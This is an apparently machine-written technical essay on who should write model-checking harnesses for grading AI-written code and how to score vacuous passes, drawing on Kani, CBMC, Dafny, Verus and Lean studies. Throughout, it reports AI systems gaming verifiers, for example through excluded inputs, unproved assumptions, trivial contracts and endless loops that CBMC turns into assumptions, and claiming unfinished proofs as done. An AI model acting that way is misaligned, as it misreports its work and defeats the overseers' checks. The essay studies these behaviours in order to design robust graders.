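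The two harnesses for `prvCheckOptions`, which reads the options in a TCP packet, make the same main assumption, that the packet contains complete Ethernet, IP and TCP headers. This agreement is only weak evidence that the assumption is right, because other expert harnesses for FreeRTOS missed a known vulnerability by assuming a complete header. AutoSOUP's harness includes more code than the other, with 107 lines in three functions compared with 33 lines in one.

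The experts used a loop bound of 41, while AutoSOUP kept its bound at 2 because it found no memory access that depended on further iterations. Amusuo and colleagues couldn't see why the experts had chosen such a high bound. A TCP header has room for at most 40 bytes of options, and an option can be a single byte, so the experts probably chose 41 to allow for up to 40 iterations and a final test. With a bound of 2, the pass depends on AutoSOUP being right about the remaining iterations. A grader that requires unwinding assertions to hold would probably reject AutoSOUP's harness.

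## Who should write the harness: a person, the grader or the AI model under test

In the studies so far, AI systems wrote harnesses for other people's code, so they had little to gain if faulty code passed. An AI model under test that writes the harness for its own submission does gain, because its code can't fail on inputs the harness excludes. To avoid this conflict of interest, a person can read each submission and write a harness for it, or the grader can fix one harness in advance and run it on every submission.

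### What each author does well

A person can work out what the task means, including what it leaves unsaid. If the task asks for the average of two exam marks out of 100, a person knows that 200 isn't a valid mark.

A bug in Hifitime, a timekeeping library, shows why it helps to start from the intended behaviour rather than the code. One function returned wrong values for long negative durations, and an existing test checked for the wrong value because somebody had written it from the function's output. As Delmas and colleagues explain, the postcondition that exposed the bug came from the documentation of how the library stores a duration.

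Writing a harness by hand takes more than an hour, and experts' mistakes can survive for years. *DafnyCert* (2026) cites a study that found faults in the specifications of three formally verified distributed systems. A person who reads a submission before writing the harness may also adapt the harness to that submission, so two submissions would face different tests.

A harness that the grader sets in advance applies the same checks to every submission, and no submission can change it. The grader can test it once with seeded bugs and valid inputs, then use it thousands of times. However, the grader has to know the function's name, argument types and return type beforehand.

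A fixed harness can also reject a reasonable design. Suppose the task asks for a queue, and the harness builds one by writing arbitrary values into the fields `head` and `len`. A submission that stores two positions instead won't compile with this harness. Even if the fields match, the submission may fail because the harness creates a state that the submission's functions never produce, such as a length greater than the capacity.

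The AI model under test can identify which states its own functions can produce. It can write a harness along with the code with little extra work, even for an interface that nobody foresaw. Delmas and colleagues argue that people don't need to trust AI-written contracts, because Kani checks each one against the implementation. When an AI coding assistant drafted contracts for Hifitime, Kani detected all three that failed.

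This argument covers only half of a contract, because Kani assumes the precondition instead of checking it. For example, in one of the three failures, the harness allowed every `Epoch`, a point in time on any of several time scales, and the run timed out because one of the scales brought a sine function into the formula. The assistant restricted the harness to a different scale, which was probably a sensible way to get a result but left the other scales unchecked. In this project, a person chose the functions and reviewed the contracts, and so could notice that the other scales were excluded.

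### Honest error and optimisation pressure

An author with no stake in the result still makes mistakes, either excluding inputs that the task allows or including ones it doesn't. These mistakes are more dangerous when the same author writes both the code and the harness, because the same oversight tends to appear in both.

Optimisation pressure pushes the mistakes in one direction. In reinforcement learning, an AI system produces several answers to each task, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, train AI systems to write Dafny contracts this way, with eight answers per group. They score each answer relative to its group:

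advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose one of the eight answers passes with a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the passing answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. These advantages are the same whether the answer passed because its code was correct or because its harness excluded the failing inputs.

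If 1% of answers contain such an exclusion, about 7.7% of groups contain at least one. On a hard task, an answer with an exclusion may be the only one in its group that passes. Training then makes exclusions more common, even without any intent to deceive.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses this process mathematically and describes an experiment in which a language model's reward from the verifier rose while its correctness fell. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studies tasks where the true reward is known. In every replication run, training against a verifier that erred towards acceptance led to a lower true reward than training on the exact reward, and the difference was statistically significant in most runs. Neither experiment used proof harnesses, but an over-constrained harness also errs towards acceptance.

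### Evidence from Dafny, Verus and Lean

The closest evidence comes from tools that check proofs. Verus verifies Rust code against contracts, much as Dafny does for its own language. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks a proof step by step. All three let an author declare a fact without proving it, which can make a proof vacuous, just as a bad assume statement can in a harness.

An early case is *AlphaVerus* (2024), a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus. It collects translations that verify and shows them to the AI system as examples for later attempts. In an experiment on 100 programs, the researchers removed the filter that normally screens these examples. At first, one translation contained an assumption that makes anything provable, and soon all of them did. Nobody was retraining the AI system, so the assumption spread only through the examples. Blocking it led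 to other workarounds, such as trivial specifications.

*ExVerus* (2026) describes a similar problem in Verus tasks translated from Dafny, many of which had preconditions and postconditions that were always true. An AI judge assessed each task five times, and 67 tasks passed by majority vote.

Protecting the contracts doesn't remove the pressure. The 2026 thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* trained a small AI system on Dafny programming tasks with fixed contracts. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed the contract or used a forbidden assumption. Average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.539.

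A closer look at five of those tasks explained some of the gain. In one, the contract required only that the result be at least 0, so returning 0 was enough. In another, the contract named a helper function that already computed the answer, and the solution just called it.

For the next run, another AI system rated all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark on difficulty, on how well the contract matched the task and on whether the contract gave the answer away. Filtering by these ratings left 1,149 tasks. This time the held-out reward started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097.

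The difference between 0.539 and 0.097 overstates the effect of weak contracts, because the filter also removed easy tasks, and the second run used a different task mix and answer format. Five tasks are also little evidence for a diagnosis. But the two examples are clear enough, and a harness that checks only for crashes has the same weakness.

If the AI system writes the contract, the reward needs more safeguards. Huang and colleagues give 0.05 for readable output, 0.15 for compiling, 0.30 for verifying, and up to 0.50 for rejecting wrong outputs. Without further rules, an empty contract that verifies would earn 0.50, while a meaningful one that fails to verify would earn 0.20. To prevent this, they give nothing for trivial clauses, unproved assumptions or altered code.

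In one comparison, the AI system got better at what its reward measured in each case. Removing the reward for rejecting wrong outputs reduced the share of wrong outputs that the contracts rejected from 22.2% to 19.1%. Removing the reward for verification instead raised that share to 29.4%, but fewer contracts verified than before the training.

*Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) reports that, outside training, agents sometimes try to claim success on proofs they haven't finished. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) repeats an earlier report of an AI prover whose invalid proofs passed because of a fault in Lean itself.

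None of these sources gives a rate that carries over to proof harnesses. A grader can measure its own rate using the Dafny thesis's definition, the share of verifier passes that involved changing the specification or using a forbidden construct.

### Unproved assumptions without a reward

Assumptions also accumulate even when a pass earns no reward. In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) verified a doubly linked list in Verus. Each element refers to both of its neighbours, and the proof has to show that all the links agree after every change. Their handwritten version, an early exercise, kept nine assume statements and three axioms (lemmas stated without proof). Working with Claude, they started with 75 assume statements and cut them to 11 over four phases.

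They then turned what they learned into a skill, a folder of instructions and examples that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. The table shows six runs that used the skill.

| List implementation | AI system | Assume statements | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array with indices | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 |
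| Array with indices | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 |
| Slot map | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 |

The skill includes an instruction for agents to minimize assumptions, but the first run still had 46. The table is a poor basis for ranking AI systems because each row is a single run, and the prompt for one of the two complete proofs also included a request for a full proof.

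It does show that counting assume statements isn't enough. The last two runs have no assume statements, but they treat most or all of the operations that change the list as correct without proving them. Antoneac and colleagues point out that the proof for the standard list can't expose bugs in its implementation. One of the two complete proofs has a different weakness, because its contracts specify little about the order of the elements.

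The skill also forbids agents to weaken a specification to hide a fault in the code, and requires them to report the fault with a counterexample. This is a good rule for an assistant, but an AI model under test lowers its own score by following it, so a grader shouldn't rely on the model to do so.

### A harness frozen before submissions arrive

SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools, is a precedent for fixing the harness in advance. The organisers fix the verification tasks, each a program with a property to check, and the competing tools have to take them as they are. The parallel is only partial, because whoever prepares an SV-COMP task knows the code and can fit the inputs to it. A grader has to prepare the harness before it sees the code, although it does know which tool will be used.

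*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) similarly keeps AI agents from changing the task. They may fill in only the proof. The theorem and the generated code around it must stay byte-for-byte identical, and each accepted proof must pass again in a clean copy of the project.

*Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software projects, treats only marked slots in the files as the submission. It accepts Lean's three standard axioms plus any the curator has approved for the task. *TLA-Verus* (2026) runs two fixed checks on each proof, one for changes to the task and one for facts the agent declared without proof.

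A grader that uses Kani or CBMC can take similar precautions. It can copy the submitted function into a clean project and use its own harness, stubs, build options and loop bounds. It can also reject code that contains assume statements or behaves differently when a model checker compiles it.

Freezing a harness also preserves any mistakes in it. If somebody finds an error after grading has begun, the grader should correct the harness and rerun it on every submission, so that all submissions are graded by the same test. This is usually practical because most harnesses run in seconds.

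### Preconditions that the AI model proposes

In another arrangement, the AI model under test proposes preconditions and the grader accepts only those that the task statement implies. This adds little for function arguments, because any accepted condition already follows from the task's own input range, which the grader can assume directly. A rejected proposal may still reveal that the task statement is missing a range.

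Proposals are more valuable for internal data structures, which the task statement usually doesn't describe. Suppose the task asks for a queue with room for eight elements, and the AI model chooses to store a starting position and a length. It also submits a condition that every valid queue meets:

```rust
fn valid(q: &Queue) -> bool {
    q.head < 8 && q.len <= 8
}
```

The task statement can't imply this, since it doesn't mention `head` or `len`. But the model checker can test the condition in two steps. First, a new queue must satisfy it. Second, starting from any queue that satisfies it, each public function must run without crashing and leave a queue that still satisfies it. Together these steps cover every queue a program can build through the public functions.

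| Proposed condition on the length | New queue | After adding an element | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len <= 8` | satisfies it | still satisfies it | accepted |
| `len < 8` | satisfies it | breaks it when the length goes from 7 to 8 | rejected |
| `len < 8 && len > 8` | breaks it | – | rejected |

An AI model that proposes too strong a condition fails the check, so the grader doesn't have to trust the AI model. The queue's fields must be private, or other code could create a queue that breaks the condition. The AI model could also make `len < 8` hold by writing a queue that refuses the eighth element. That queue never crashes, but it doesn't do what the task asks, so the harness must assert that the queue accepts eight elements.

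When nobody has written the permitted inputs as code, test calls can replace them, much as in Spec-Harness. In the dataset for *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), each method comes with calls and expected results, which Dafny checks using only the method's contract. A test that calls `mean` with 200 and 100 would therefore expose a contract that requires both arguments to be below 128.

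The contract's author could also supply evidence that the contract is strong. *DafnyCert* produces certificates showing that a Dafny specification is weak or strong. Anyone can check a certificate with Dafny's ordinary commands, without trusting the tools that produced it.

### A second AI system that hasn't seen the solution

A second AI system can write the harness from the task statement alone. It can't copy a mistake from the code, as happened with the Hifitime test, and it gains nothing when the code passes. But if both systems run the same model, the second may overlook the same inputs as the first.

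AI-written checks can also be too strict. *Veritas* (2026) generates programs that judge whether an agent has completed a task. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, these programs accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The benchmarks' official checks tended to be too lenient instead. A harness author who can't see the code may also write checks that are too strict, because they have to guess which behaviour counts as correct. The grader should therefore run the harness on several correct solutions with different designs before using it.

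The second AI system can also look for flaws in the harness. In *AlphaVerus*, one AI system looks for simple, often trivial solutions to each generated specification, such as returning an empty array. If one of them verifies, AlphaVerus discards the translation. A grader can run the same check before it freezes a harness. This would probably have exposed the Dafny contract that accepted 0 as an answer.

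If the second AI system is also in training, its reward shouldn't depend on whether submissions pass, because that would create the same pressure as before. The grader could instead reward it for catching seeded bugs while passing correct solutions.

### Contributors and reviewers

Each of the Rust standard library verification challenges names parts of the library to verify. Contributors submit harnesses and contracts for those parts, and reviewers decide whether to accept the work. A convenient assumption would also help a contributor finish a challenge, but the contributor can't choose the code to suit the assumption, because the library already exists.

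According to Delmas and colleagues, more than half of the library's unsafe functions have safety preconditions that appear only in English comments. So besides running Kani, a reviewer has to judge whether each contract means the same thing as the comment. Much of the routine work needs no author, since the project also runs 16,748 harnesses that Kani's Autoharness tool generated.

This kind of review suits a library that many people will use for years. It is too slow for training, where the Dafny thesis estimates nearly 200,000 verifier calls for a single run. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 3,300 hours. People can instead review the harness before training and inspect a sample of the passes.

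### Which arrangement suits which task

| Task | Author of the harness | What the AI model under test may supply |
|---|---|---|
| Function with a fixed signature and simple arguments | The grader, before submissions arrive | Only the code |
| Data structure with a free choice of internal design | The grader, using only public functions | A condition for valid states, which the model checker tests |
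| Change to an existing program | The grader, with assumptions checked at every call | Preconditions |
| Open task where the AI model designs the interface | A person or a second AI system, once the interface is known | A draft harness for review |
| Task that tests the ability to write harnesses | The AI model under test | The harness, which the grader scores with seeded bugs |

In the fourth row, the harness author should see the interface but not the function bodies. The AI model can submit the interface first and the code later. For an important program, a person should also review the result.

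In the last row, someone other than the AI model should write the code under test, so that the model can't hide its own faults. Only the grader should know what the seeded bugs are.

It is still unclear how far AI judges can replace human reviewers. *AlphaVerus*, *ExVerus* and *Vero* all use AI judges as filters, but in Li and colleagues' tests on kernel code, an AI system that made the final decision dismissed four of 40 real bugs. There is also no agreement on how strict a grader should be. For training, an over-constrained harness looks worse than one that unfairly fails some correct code, because training makes the model exploit vacuous passes more often.

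No published study seems to compare all three kinds of harness author on the same submissions, or to reward an AI system for passing Kani or CBMC with its own harness. The case against letting the AI model under test write its own harness therefore rests on the Dafny, Verus and Lean results and on the incentive itself.

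## Turning a verdict and its sanity checks into a grade

A grader may have a verdict, cover results, a coverage report and a seeded-bug score for the same submission. To turn these into a grade, it needs a fixed order of checks, a rule for vacuous passes and an estimate of how much faulty code still passes.

### The order of the checks

1. Validate the harness. It should pass the reference solution and a few other correct solutions with every cover statement satisfied, and it should expose every seeded bug.
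2. Freeze the harness together with its stubs, build options, loop bounds and the version of the model checker. Then try some new seeded bugs on it.
3. Run the submission.
4. If the submission passes, confirm that executions reached the assertions in this run.
5. Read the coverage report for submitted code that no execution ran.
6. Score the submission.

Step 2 needs new bugs because a harness that somebody has repaired until it exposes a given set will always score well on that set. *Bounded Loops* shows how misleading such a score can be. It tests checkers that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. The researchers damaged finished work on purpose and repaired the checkers until they accepted none of 171 damaged versions. They then froze the checkers and tried a different kind of damage, which kept a file's structure but removed its content. This time the checkers accepted 14 of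 60, or 23%. (The first count was 21 of 67, but in seven cases the change hadn't made the work wrong. One task required tests without fixed delays, and emptying a test removes its delays.)

If a new bug slips past the frozen harness, the grader should record the score before repairing anything.

Steps 4 and 5 matter only for passes, because a failed verdict comes with a counterexample, which is an execution that reaches the failed check. The grader can replay it as an ordinary test to make sure the task allows the input and that the crash is in the submitted code.

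For step 5, the summary described in Kani's *Source coverage* counts the regions and functions that executions missed in each file. The grader then looks for an input the task allows that enters the missed region in an ordinary run. If there is one, the harness excludes too much and has to go back to step 1. If there isn't, the region is probably dead code and shouldn't affect the score.

Some runs end without a verdict. In the survey by Kolyakov and colleagues, 109 of the 2,005 artifacts didn't finish within the main limits on time and memory, but 52 of those finished with larger limits, so a second attempt is worthwhile. Submissions that remain undecided should stay in the total and earn no credit. If 160 of 200 submissions pass and 20 are undecided, the pass rate is 80%, and leaving out the undecided ones raises it to 89%. *Bounded Loops* lost 84 of 233 test cases this way at first, and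 the error rate on the rest looked perfect. An AI model in training could also learn to write code that is slow to check if undecided runs didn't count against it. The rule can deny credit to correct but complicated code, so the grader should publish the number of undecided runs.

### How a submission can make a sound harness vacuous

Validation shows that executions get through the harness when it calls the reference solution. A submission can still stop them. Here is `process_record` with the original off-by-one error and two new lines:

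```c
void process_record(uint8_t *dst) {
    size_t n = get_record_count();
    if (n == 10)
        while (1) {}
    for (size_t i = 0; i <= n; ++i)
        dst[i] = handle_record(i);
}
```

With a ten-element buffer and counts from 0 to 10, only a count of 10 leads to a write past the end, and the function now hangs on that count. CBMC can simplify an endless loop like this one to `assume(0)`, which discards the execution. CBMC then finds no violation, because the submission has in effect added an assumption to the grader's harness. The help text in CBMC's *Add option not to transform self-loops into assumes* lists `--no-self-loops-to-assumptions` as the option that prevents this. According to Peter Schrammel's note on the change (CBMC, 2018), the simplification is an optimisation that isn't compatible with termination checking.

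A bare cover after the call still succeeds because the call returns for counts from 0 to 9. A cover for a count of 10 succeeds before the call and fails after it, which exposes the endless loop. The grader should also set the option explicitly so that an unwinding assertion can fail on that loop.

An early exit has the same effect. Certora's *Vacuity* gives a smart-contract example in which a rule requires an amount larger than the user's balance and then calls a function that subtracts that amount. In the Solidity version used there, a subtraction that goes below zero reverts, which cancels the call. No execution reaches the rule's final assertion, so the rule passes even though that assertion is always false. With a compiler that let the number wrap round instead, executions would reach the assertion and the rule would fail, which is a good reason to freeze the compiler version as well.

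Reachability checks don't help if the submission avoids the risky operation. A `mean` that always returns 0 satisfies every cover and has 100% coverage, but it contains no addition that could overflow. The grader could compare the number of built-in checks with that of the reference solution, but a correct submission may also contain few of them, for example if it calls Rust's own `midpoint` function. A better check is to assert a property of the result. Asserting that it lies between the two arguments rules out the constant 0 but still accepts a function that returns `a`. For `mean`, the harness can assert the exact answer, which is easy to state in 16-bit arithmetic. For larger tasks, ordinary tests can cover the intended behaviour.

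### What a vacuous pass earns

*Bounded Loops* has a useful rule for deciding who is responsible when a check can't be completed. Suppose a checker can't read a file. If the agent was supposed to write the file, the checker should reject the work. If the file is the checker's own reference data, the agent can't fix it, so the checker should report that it has no verdict. The two failures can look identical, so the result depends on who owned the file, which the task's author decided in advance.

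The same rule works for vacuous passes:

| Cause | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grader's harness, stubs or options | The cover also fails on the reference solution | The task is void for everyone |
| The submitted code | The cover succeeds on the reference solution but fails on the submission | No credit for this submission |
| A harness written by the AI model under test | No execution reaches the assertions | No credit for this submission |

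A void task has to be void for failed submissions too, even though their counterexamples may be valid, because keeping the failures and dropping the passes would lower the average. The grader can repair the harness and rerun it on the saved submissions.

A correct submission may need more loop iterations than the reference solution. If an unwinding assertion fails, the grader should therefore raise the loop bound and run the submission again before assigning a grade.

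The rule for harnesses written by the AI model also penalises honest mistakes. But if such a pass earned any credit, an AI model that couldn't solve a task would gain by excluding the inputs on which its code fails. *TLA-Verus* likewise gives no credit for proofs that assume what they should prove.

### The grades for `mean`

The table applies these rules to the faulty and the repaired `mean`. The task allows any two `u8` values, the grader wrote the harness, and overflow checking is on, which is the default according to Kani's *Soundness*. Both covers come before the call.

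| Assumption | Code | Raw verdict | Call reached | Sum exceeds 255 | Coverage | Seeded bugs exposed | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | faulty | failed | satisfied | satisfied | 100% | 4/4 | fail |
| none | repaired | successful | satisfied | satisfied | 100% | 4/4 | pass |
| both below 128 | faulty | successful | satisfied | unsatisfiable | 100% | 2/4 | void |
| both below 128 | repaired | successful | satisfied | unsatisfiable | 100% | 2/4 | void |
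| contradictory | faulty | successful | unreachable | unreachable | 0% | 0/4 | void |
| contradictory | repaired | successful | unreachable | unreachable | 0% | 0/4 | void |

Five of the six raw verdicts are successful, but only one earns a pass. Under each of the two bad harnesses, the faulty and repaired functions get identical results in every column, so the grader can't give them different grades.

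If the AI model under test had written the harness, the last four rows would read "no credit" instead of "void". That seems harsh for the repaired function, which is correct. To be fairer, a grader can delete the assumptions, rerun the model checker and give full credit for a pass.

### For and against thresholds

A minimum coverage requirement is easy to state and automate, and it would catch the contradictory harness. It also settles individual cases without argument, which helps when nobody can review thousands of runs.

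A coverage threshold would be a crude test for the surveyed artifacts. Only eight of the 124 with coverage below 50% were vacuous, and leaving out the one-line placeholders raises the median coverage for 41 of the others to 96%. A 90% threshold would have flagged about 430 artifacts. Neither threshold would catch the harness that limits `mean` to values below 128.

Amusuo and colleagues list coverage among five requirements for a useful harness, but ask for as much coverage as possible and set no minimum. The other four are that the harness checks the intended function, reaches a verdict within the available resources, neither hides real errors nor reports impossible ones, and stays readable enough to maintain. These goals can conflict. For example, a low loop bound helps a run finish but may leave code unchecked.

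A minimum seeded-bug score tests more of the setup than coverage does, but easy bugs can inflate it. The harness that restricts both arguments to values below 128 exposes two of four bugs. With 16 more bugs that crash on every input, the harness exposes 18 of 20, or 90%, but still misses the original fault. A percentage is useful when the task is to write a harness, because it can give credit for partial success.

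Requiring code to pass more checks after a successful verdict can't let more faulty code through. *Bounded Loops* proves this for any two checks that must both pass, however unreliable the added one is. The only errors an AI judge that reads the submission can add are therefore unfair failures, as long as its approval never replaces the model checker's verdict.

### A batch of 200 submissions

In an invented example, 160 of 200 submissions are correct and 40 are faulty. The harness passes all the correct ones, but it also hides the faults in 12 (30%) of the faulty ones, so those pass too. The published pass rate is therefore 86% (172 of 200) when it should be 80%, and about one pass in 14 is wrong.

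A seeded-bug score can help correct the count of faulty submissions. Suppose the harness exposed 14 of 20 seeded bugs, or 70%. If it also fails 70% of the faulty submissions, and 28 failed, there are 28 / 0.7 = 40 faulty submissions in total.

The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, also allows for correct code that fails. Let c be the share of submissions that are correct, p the share that pass, q₁ the share of correct code that passes and q₀ the share of faulty code that fails. The passes consist of correct code that passes and faulty code that slips through:

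p = q₁c + (1 − q₀)(1 − c)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the unknown share:

c = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, p is 0.86, q₀ is 0.7 and q₁ is 1, so c = 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when an AI system judges the answers, with q₀ and q₁ estimated from answers whose true labels are known. Here, q₀ is estimated from seeded bugs and q₁ from correct solutions with different designs.

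The two kinds of error can offset each other in the pass rate. If the harness also failed 5% of the correct submissions, 152 correct and 12 faulty ones would pass. The pass rate would be 82%, close to the true rate, but 20 individual grades would be wrong. Training uses the individual grades, and correcting the average does not fix them.

### Why the estimate is rough

Twenty seeded bugs are a small sample. With 14 of 20 exposed, a standard 95% interval for the true exposure rate runs from 48% to 85%. Dividing the 28 failures by these rates gives between 33 and 58 faulty submissions, so the corrected pass rate could be from 71% to 84%.

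The estimate also gets less precise as the harness gets weaker. Its variance grows as 1/J², where J is q₀ + q₁ − 1, according to a 2014 result by Lang and Reiczigel that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites. For a harness that passes all correct code, 1/J² is about 2 if the harness exposes 70% of faults and about 11 if it exposes 30%.

A larger problem is that seeded bugs may not resemble the faults in real submissions. The harness that limits `mean` to values below 128 exposes half of the seeded bugs but not the 8-bit addition, which is probably the most common real fault. If all 40 faulty submissions contained it, all 200 submissions would pass, and the corrected estimate would be 0 / 0.5 = 0 faulty submissions.

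Using one shared correction is especially risky when comparing AI models. Suppose two AI models each submit 200 programs, 40 of them faulty, but the harness hides 10% of the first model's faulty programs and 50% of the second's. They get 164 and 180 passes, a false gap of 16. If the grader corrects both results as if the harness hid 30% of faulty programs, it estimates about 51 faulty programs for the first model and 29 for the second, which widens the false gap to about 23. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns about this use of a shared correction.

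Checking some of the passes by hand gives evidence about real faults, but it requires a fairly large sample. A sample of 30 of the 172 passes would contain about two faulty programs on average, and nearly one in ten such samples would contain none. When a seeded bug reveals a gap that the grader can close, it is much better to repair the harness and rerun the batch than to correct the average.

### What a published score should state

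Delmas and colleagues describe Kani's guarantees as conditional on the harness, so a pass rate should be reported with a description of the harness. The last column is for the `mean` harness that has no assumptions.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Every restriction on the inputs, including those in generators and contracts | None, all 65,536 pairs |
| Bounds | Loop bounds and size limits, and whether the unwinding assertions held | No loops |
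| Stubs | The functions replaced and the values that each stub can return | None |
| Coverage | The share of submitted code that ran, the number of lines counted and the cover results | 100% of one line, all covers satisfied |
| Seeded-bug score | Bugs exposed and bugs seeded, who chose them, and whether they were new when the harness was frozen | 4 of 4, chosen by the harness's author |
| Harness author | A person, the grader's program or an AI system, and whether the author had seen the submissions | The grader, before submissions arrived |

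The number of passes, failures, undecided runs and void tasks belongs with the score, as does any correction of the pass rate.

A short label may help readers who won't study each assumption. Antoneac and colleagues grade their Verus proofs by how much each leaves unproved. "None" means the proof covers all the code, "narrow" means it trusts one small helper, "moderate" means some of the main operations rely on assumptions, and "full" means most or all of them do. A grader could label its use of stubs similarly, but the label wouldn't show whether an input restriction matches the task.

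The tool's version and settings also affect the result. Kolyakov and colleagues found that FreeRTOS lacked some newer default checks because it still used CBMC 5.95.1. Kani lets users switch off its default checks one by one. Two graders could therefore run the same harness on the same code and check it for different faults.
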